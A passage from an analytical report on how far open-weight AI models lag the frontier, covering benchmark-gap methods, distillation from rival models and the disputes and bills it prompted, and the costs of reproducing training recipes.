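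Open models trailed the frontier by an average of eight ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress, which supports the longer estimate of the lag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in cybersecurity by running models on its own hacking tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The low end of the newer range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering. On these, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. The high end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps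 that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cybersecurity index. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

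### Timing each score separately

An alternative is to measure the lag on each benchmark separately. Researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measure the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. On several benchmarks, for instance, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross certain thresholds and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open one, giving a lag of 4.3 months for each.

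The threshold method can record several gaps of different lengths from one release. Suppose closed models reach 30% on a test in January, 40% in April and 50% in July. No open model reaches 30% until November, when a new one scores 50%. The gaps are ten, seven and four months, an average of seven. Raschka's method would record four, because it considers only the level the new model reached. The threshold method tends to give longer gaps because it measures how long each level was available only from closed models. One of its gaps for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months, although the model was closer to the frontier than that.

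By spring 2026, this method gave about 110 usable readings on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly accessible, and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

| Estimate | What it covers | What counts as a match | Gap |
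|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | No significant difference in ECI score | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of reruns | 4 months (6 if the score must be higher) |
| Threshold method, spring 2026 | 17 separate benchmarks | First open model across each threshold | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
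| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity only | Similar results on AISI's tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity only | Similar score on Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, one day | Equal or higher index score | 3 months |

### Looking backward and looking forward

The figures in the table give the age of the frontier performance that the best open models now match. A laboratory or government usually wants the forward-looking gap, which is the time until open models match today's best closed model. On 3 December that gap could not yet be measured for Claude Fable 5.2, because no open model had reached its score of 368.

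The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and R1 could be dated to September 2024, when o1-preview was released, or to January 2025, when R1 was. Dating each gap by the closed model's release makes recent gaps look too short, although it seems to answer the forward-looking question of how long open models will take to catch up. Among closed models released in the past six months, every completed gap is shorter than six months, because a longer one can't have ended yet. Dating gaps by the open model's release avoids this distortion but describes only gaps that have ended.

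For older closed models, we can already measure how long open models took to match them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) did this for three closed models, each chosen to mark the start of an era. For reasoning, they found a lag of 8.5 months, about twice the figure usually given for o1-preview and R1, because the first R1 was still 12.1 points short on their tests and only the May 2025 version closed the gap. For agents, they found a lag of 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

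Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they base this on three hand-picked starting points, which are weak evidence of a trend. They also tested GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5, and open models took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 is used as the starting point, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap on Artificial Analysis's main index shrank from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Dborin extended a similar trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* to predict when open models would reach the frontier, but on the predicted date Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The threshold readings show the gap growing over much the same period, so even the direction of the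 trend depends on the choice of tests.

### Which way the errors push

Developers can more easily tune a model to a benchmark, or train it on the questions, when the questions are public. If developers of open models do this more than the leading closed laboratories, public tests understate the gap, which would account for most of the difference between the public and private results. For example, Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on tests by Cloutier and colleagues, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it. Results on a test that few developers are likely to have trained for also suggest that public tests understate the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 study of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months.

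The gap measured on private tests is probably too long, however. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run an open model through another company that promises not to store data. Faults in that company's setup can lower the model's score without anyone noticing. Developers of closed models may also have been exposed to some private questions. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have to send them to closed models over the internet. Any benefit from this exposure helps closed models reach a given score sooner, which lengthens the measured gap.

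How evaluators run open models can also make the gap look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, and thinks it slightly underrated them as a result.

Uneven coverage can make the measured gap too long or too short. If nobody has tested the first open model to reach a threshold, the gap is measured to a later open model and comes out too long. Epoch gave this warning about its October 2025 estimate, because several new open models did not yet have enough results for an ECI score. If the first closed model is missing, the gap is measured from a later one and comes out too short. In the threshold data, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each recorded first crossing was plausible, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, always to keep a result it had judged implausible. The first model over a threshold is also often one that scored a little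 above its true level by chance. Because most benchmarks include more closed models, this happens more often on the closed side and lengthens the gap.

Private tests don't always show a long gap between open and closed models. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and it keeps most of its tasks private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's results and estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

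In the first half of 2026, open models seem more likely to trail the frontier in general ability by six to eight months than by four or ten. Epoch's stricter figure and the seven months implied by its gap in points both fall in that range, but they aren't independent support because they share many benchmarks with the other estimates.

Even this leaves out closed models that outsiders can't test, which makes the gap look shorter than it is. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Open developers also take time to release a finished model, so the error is the difference between the closed and open developers' delays, and outsiders seldom know either delay.

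### Why the gap is not the lag of a technique

An open model can match a frontier model's score even if its developer doesn't know all the frontier's post-training methods, because the score also depends on pre-training compute and data. The date of a match also depends on when each developer chose to release. In the summer of 2024, the gap on Epoch's index briefly closed when Llama 3.1 405B drew level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model and Anthropic used 2.7 × 10^25, so the extra compute may have made up for weaker methods. Within two months, in September, OpenAI's o1-mini reopened the gap by almost nine points with its new reasoning training.

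Differences in compute can also hide progress in methods. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148.2 on the index against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. With as much compute as OpenAI, Moonshot might have matched GPT-5 sooner, so the six-month gap isn't a reliable measure of how long Moonshot needed to learn OpenAI's methods.

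Two models built on the same base give a cleaner comparison. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Any improvement over GLM-5.2 therefore comes from post-training, though the comparison doesn't show which technique was responsible or when a closed laboratory first used it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability, so a gap measured up to the release of the weights includes that delay.

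Some techniques may depend on resources that a rival can't get by copying the method. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead through online reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps learning from its users' feedback. A developer with few users could understand this method and still lack the data for it.

The gap also describes only large developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, not groups with small budgets.

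### Models that run on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the frontier was ahead of open models small enough to run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small open models over time and another to those of frontier models, then averaged the time between the two lines. The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index. It was longest on Chatbot Arena, which is based on user votes, at 12.4 months, although small models were improving faster there than frontier models.

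Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the gap in real use may be longer. The estimate also covers only running a finished model, not training one, which usually takes far more hardware. Many of the models in Epoch's data came from large companies such as Alibaba, Google and Microsoft.

The card's memory, just under 30 gigabytes in binary units, limits the size of the model. A model with 40 billion parameters, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, takes up 20 gigabytes. Its working memory for 8,000 tokens of text takes another 6.6, and the supporting software about 2. Reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory grows to 15 gigabytes, which leaves room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

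## How much does training on a rival's outputs shorten the wait?

Alpaca, Sky-T1, s1 and SERA all learned from answers that a stronger model had written. This method, called distillation, lets an outsider skip much of the costly search for a new capability. A follower probably needs several times less compute as a result. The number of months this saves is harder to establish, and American officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about it.

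### Imitation in place of trial and error

Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem once in 1,000 attempts. During RLVR it might write eight answers, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999^8, or 0.8%. Otherwise, all eight get a reward of 0 and the model learns almost nothing, but the developer still pays to generate them. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time needs two attempts on average to produce a correct solution, which the weaker model (the student) can then learn from by SFT.

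A teacher's solution also gives the student more information than a reward does. A right-or-wrong mark provides at most one bit about an answer that may run to thousands of words. In SFT, the student is trained to reproduce every word of the solution, so it learns which step to try first and when to check the result.

In its original, stricter sense, distillation trained a student model to match the probability p_T(w) that a teacher model gave to every possible next word w. It did this by minimising −Σ p_T(w) log p_S(w), where p_S(w) is the student's own probability. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the full set of teacher probabilities. An outsider sees only the word the teacher produced, so the sum reduces to −log p_S(w) for that word, and the training is ordinary SFT on text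 from another model.

A stronger model can also help with reinforcement learning. It can write thousands of new tasks for the student and grade the attempts where no program can. If the task is to explain opportunity cost, the teacher could write a marking scheme that gives one point for naming the best alternative given up and another for a sound example, then score the student's answers against it. These scores replace those of the reward model in RLHF, so the developer doesn't have to pay people to rank answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using its Claude models both to write tasks and to grade answers.

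Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, points out that outputs from some teacher models unexpectedly make a student model worse, so developers still have to experiment to find out which data helps.

### What R1's smaller copies kept

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at several sizes, using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects the scores in a table. The table lists R1 at 37 billion parameters, the number it uses for any one token, rather than its full 671 billion.

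| Model | Parameters in use | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much the score drops from the largest student to the smallest depends heavily on the test. It drops by 10 points on MATH500 and by 44 on AIME, which has much harder problems. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

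Even the largest student did not fully match R1. Muennighoff and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary post-trained version of the same model, scored 26.7 on AIME and 49.0 on GPQA. From that baseline, distillation closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME and 58% on GPQA. Science questions depend more on facts, which a model learns mostly in pre-training, and 4 billion tokens of worked answers can add only a limited number of them.

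The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model about 20 times its size, on AIME and equalled it on MATH500. On GPQA it was 15 points behind, so the maths results alone overstate how well distillation can replace a twentyfold increase in model size. Even in maths, the comparison overstates the effect of distillation, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in the subject.

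### How much compute distillation saves

Ho asks whether such savings could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho distrusts the R1 results, which on their own might suggest that distillation is enough, because the savings differ so much between tests: distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH500. Ho looks instead for cases where a model kept its abilities across a wide range of tests.

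He finds two cases, and calls the evidence shoddy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its recipe included more than distillation, so distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall. Olmo 3's saving is in training tokens and the mini models' saving is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

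From this Ho infers a saving of several times, and guesses "weakly" that it falls short of ten. A follower with a tenth of the compute and a threefold saving would still be at a threefold disadvantage. He gives four reasons for caution:

- A student much smaller than its teacher can't hold the same range of abilities. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could.
- Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which makes the saving look larger than it is.
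- A leading laboratory can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to chosen customers.
- Reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

Ho also doubts that followers could close a tenfold gap through knowledge that spreads when staff change companies and papers are published.

If the effective compute behind frontier models (raw compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor of g each year, cutting the compute a follower needs by a factor of s saves roughly 12 × log(s)/log(g) months. With g = 10, chosen purely for illustration, a threefold cut saves 5.7 months and a fivefold cut saves 8.4. The gap of six to eight months between open and closed models already includes any benefit from distillation, so on these assumptions it would be about a year or more without it. This probably overstates the effect of distillation, because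 the formula assumes that only compute holds a follower back and ignores that leading laboratories also distil their own models.

Distillation also cannot start until people outside the laboratory can use the teacher model. Anthropic found that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. For a narrow skill, the wait after the teacher's release can be just weeks, as it was for Sky-T1 and s1.

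### Why copiers still need reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes up most of the compute, and another model can't generate them instead. Lambert considers this the most neglected point in the debate.

Each reinforcement learning update raises the probability of successful answers that the model was already somewhat likely to write. To use an answer from a different model (the teacher) in such an update, a developer would have to weight it by the probability that the model being trained (the student) would write it, divided by the probability that the teacher would. That ratio is a product with one factor for every word. If the student gives each word a probability 10% lower than the teacher does, the ratio after 1,000 words is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^−46, so the answer has practically no influence on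 the update.

SFT avoids this problem, but it shows the student how the teacher recovers from the teacher's mistakes, and the student makes different ones. An agent that makes a mistake at step 20 of a long task may end up in a situation that appears nowhere in its training data. On-policy distillation avoids this second problem because the student learns from its own attempts, but it needs the teacher's probabilities. Moonshot had those for the specialist models it merged into Kimi K3, but not for Claude.

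A follower therefore needs its own tasks, its own software for running them and enough chips to generate millions of attempts. Lambert concludes from the Chinese laboratories' published research that they have excellent systems for this. He doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in their post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. But he and Ho both think that a large set of outputs from a frontier model can noticeably improve a follower's post-training, and that the follower must then do expensive training of its own.

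### What Chinese developers have copied

Some training on rivals' outputs is publicly documented. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, two months after o1-preview came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, adding translations to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and using them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other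 people's breakthroughs.

These projects were small compared with what American companies alleged in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that Google counted over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini models, and that OpenAI, in a memo to Congress, accused DeepSeek of copying. Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, and said these broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China.

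| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |

Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to matter, since the SFT data for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion. The same arithmetic gives DeepSeek 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert calls this share negligible, but DeepSeek needed only 4 billion to distil R1 into the Qwen models. He may still be right about a model of DeepSeek's full size. He also calls quantity a crude measure, and s1 needed only 1,000 examples.

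Anthropic's figures are counts of requests, so they don't show how many of the answers went into training or how much any model improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it presents the campaigns as support for the chip export controls it has long argued for. MiniMax is its best-documented case, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model in question and could compare the timing with MiniMax's public plans.

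In a September 2026 joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

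The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' progress. That is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because a company can make millions of requests to a rival's model and still get most of its progress from its own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

The DeepSeek entry also has a problem with dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the 12 models were released. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after even the period the agencies give.

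The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek kept using both names, releasing a new R1 in May 2025 and several updates to V3 up to that December. The December update could have been trained on outputs from every model on the list. But the entry gives no version numbers, and it describes R1 as "released in early 2025". The only listed models that could have been used to train that R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one listed as "GPT-4 Mini". The list doesn't include o1, the model whose reasoning R1 matched. The advisory may be good evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models during 2025, but it does little to explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 in 130 days.

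The Chinese government rejected the accusations on 9 September. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) takes its title from the foreign ministry's reply. The commerce ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. AsiaOne reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but had promised nothing specific. The six companies appear to have made no detailed public reply. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation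 as the main reason the gap has narrowed.

In November the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and another House committee found that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Their investigation drew partly on the September advisory, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

### Countermeasures and bills

Laboratories can make copying harder by looking for unusual patterns of use, checking who their customers are and sharing warnings with one another. They can also hide their models' reasoning, which is the most valuable part of an answer for training a student model. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users, and Lambert suspects it did so for fear of distillation. The s1 team had built its training set from such reasoning.

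Such measures also inconvenience ordinary customers. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, and in 2026 it tightened the rules for how outside software may handle the encrypted record. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some developers will have to change programs that shorten long conversations, or accept that Claude answers without its earlier reasoning.

Weakening the answers themselves is more contentious. Anthropic built a hidden safeguard that did this into Claude Fable 5, and researchers couldn't tell whether it had affected the answers they received. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) quotes the company's June apology: "We made the wrong trade-off". Anthropic now openly sends suspected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three months after the apology, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that laboratories "subtly alter" their responses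 to suspected distillers.

Lambert thinks it is close to impossible to stop distillation completely while labs sell access to their best models. Countermeasures probably delay the first copy of a new capability more than later ones. Once one open-weight model has the capability, everyone else can train on its outputs instead, as the SERA team did with GLM-4.6.

Congress has considered legal penalties. H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, would have federal agencies identify foreign organisations that illicitly extract the capabilities of closed American models. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions. It would also let the government add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*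 (2026) records that Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April 2026, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Even if it passes, its direct reach might be small. The Congressional Budget Office expected the penalties to affect very few additional people and organisations, according to its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation supports the aim but asks for changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

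A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write voluntary guidance against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among developers of open models. Pat Harrigan, the bill's sponsor, says in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) that rivals can copy American models for "5 to 10% of the spend". He gives no source for the figure, which implies a larger saving than Ho thinks likely.

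The executive branch has mostly issued warnings. The White House published a memorandum on distillation in April. But as of October, it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### Telling copying from skill

The most direct test would be to train two copies of one base model with equal compute, one with a rival's outputs in its data and one without. The difference in f on tests that neither copy was tuned for would be distillation's contribution. Moonshot or Alibaba could run this experiment and may well have done so, but neither has much reason to publish the result. Outsiders could run it on a smaller scale with an open-weight teacher, but they would learn less about frontier models.

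Changes in access offer another way to estimate the effect. If a laboratory cuts off a type of output that its rivals trained on, their progress should slow in the skills that output taught and continue in others. Anthropic's new rules on reasoning, which began with accounts created from 31 August 2026, provide a date from which to look for such a slowdown. Any effect would take months to appear, and it would be small if the rivals switched to another model's outputs.

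The House chairmen cite an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because access to Mythos was restricted, Z.ai would have had little chance to train on its answers. It could still have learned a good deal from weaker models, since the three agencies accuse it of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The case suggests that a follower can reach a capability without copying the model that had it first.

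Researchers have also looked for fingerprints, such as words that one family of models uses unusually often. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give the method, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. At best, a fingerprint shows that one model was trained on text from another, but it can't show how much that training helped.

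The strongest public evidence of independent skill is the method DeepSeek published with R1, which works without a teacher model. The TinyZero group soon made it work on a small base model. DeepSeek may have used outputs from American models elsewhere in its training, but no American laboratory had published this method for it to copy.

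## What does a reproduction cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

The final run of s1 took seven GPU-hours, and DeepSeek put the post-training of R1 at $294,000. Each figure covers only part of what a newcomer would have to pay for: the base model, the training data, the outputs of any teacher model, failed experiments, the final run, evaluation and staff. Developers usually publish the cost of the final run because it is easy to calculate by multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price.

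### What Olmo 3's $2.75 million covers

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's report on its fully open model, is unusually detailed about cost, giving the number of days each stage took and the total in dollars. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. That is about 1.38 million GPU-hours (56 × 24 × 1,024), or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

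The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training took nine. On the same basis, the nine days cost $442,000, which is an upper limit because some stages needed only part of the cluster. SFT used the whole cluster for four trials at different learning rates (the size of each update to the model), which together cost $74,000. If the first five days of reinforcement learning ran on 224 GPUs, as a later extension did, they cost $54,000, compared with $246,000 for the whole cluster.

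That extension ran for 21 days after the first release and produced Olmo 3.1 Think. It cost about $226,000, three times as much as all four SFT trials.

Some of the $2.75 million went to idle or wasted time. Pre-training used only half the cluster for its first nine and a half days, and the idle half cost about $233,000. Instability later wasted at least a day of reinforcement learning.

A company that starts from someone else's model has very different costs. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. They put the cost of the final run, which took three weeks of GPU time, at under $450,000. The table shows which costs the two headline figures include.

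| Cost line | Olmo 3 Think: $2.75 million | Thomson: under $450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Included (47 of the 56 days) | Left out; Alibaba paid for it |
| Data | Left out | Left out |
| Teacher outputs | Left out | Little to count, as there was no large-scale distillation |
| Failed experiments | Left out, apart from the last trial runs | Left out |
| Final run | Included | Included |
| Evaluation | Included between stages | Not itemised |
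| Staff | Left out | Left out |

Headline cost figures can omit expenses larger than the ones they include. Olmo 3 had 30 core contributors. If each cost Ai2 $200,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, half a year of their time would cost $3 million, more than the whole GPU bill. American agencies found that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omitted the cost of the teacher model.

### Finding the recipe and running it

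Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger model. The $2.75 million excludes that development work. Lambert suggests a multiplier of 10 to 100 for developing a recipe, which would turn the $442,000 ceiling into $4.4 million to $44 million. The true figure for Olmo 3 is probably near or below the bottom of that range, because training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth of the compute of training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data.

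Other developers' ratios also vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The ratio is much lower in *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a training corpus written entirely by language models. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, and exploration took the rest. The total excludes calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the examples used to train the smaller models that produced the corpus.

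Thomson has the widest gap between the cost of the final run and the total cost of development. Chen and colleagues estimate the total at about $40 million, roughly 90 times the cost of the final run. This includes staff, all compute, pay for experts in law and other fields, and contracts with vendors. The team had fewer than 36 engineers and scientists and never used more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at once. Most of the money went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse, so its next model should cost much less. An outsider without that infrastructure would have to build or borrow it.

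Some developers list what their compute figures leave out. The table of GPU-hours in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) adds up to about 53,000 hours on H200 chips but excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, so that total would be enough only for a team that got everything right the first time.

Labs that copy published recipes still run many experiments of their own. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though both can learn from the leading laboratories' published work. One reason is that the best settings depend on the base model. Ettinger and colleagues repeated each post-training stage with different settings because they could not predict from theory which would work. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range, then searching again around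 the best ones.

Evaluation adds to the cost because reasoning models write long answers and their scores vary between runs. When the Olmo 3 team tested the same model repeatedly on GPQA, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.48 points. At that level of variation, comparing two models with a standard error of half a point on the difference takes 2 × 1.48² / 0.5², or about 18 runs of each model. A developer who runs each model only once saves money but may pick one that scored higher by chance.

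### How fast related costs are falling

Researchers have measured several costs relevant to replication. The table lists the factor by which each cost falls per year, so "3 times" means the cost drops to a third each year.

| What becomes cheaper | Fall per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed test score | 5 to 10 times | Three benchmarks, April 2024 to November 2025 |
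| The same, using prices per token | 9 to 900 times | Several benchmarks and score levels |
| The part of the fall due to better algorithms | About 3 times | Open-weight models, after removing hardware |
| The part due to hardware | About 1.3 times | Prices and performance of AI chips |
| Training compute for a fixed level of capability | 6 times (1 to 50), or 9 times (3 to 40) | Frontier models, on a combined scale |
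| Pre-training compute for fixed performance | 2.7 times | 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 |

The figure of 5 to 10 times comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026). The paper multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, then estimates how quickly that cost fell at a constant score. This method accounts for newer models using more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Estimates based on the price per token leave out the extra tokens, which partly explains how they can reach 900 times a year. These estimates also include the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

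Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better algorithms from other causes of falling prices. Any company can sell access to these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the algorithmic part of the fall as 3.22 times a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Better hardware contributes another factor of 1.3, for a combined fall of about 4.2 times a year. Most of the remaining price decline probably reflects shrinking profit margins on closed models.

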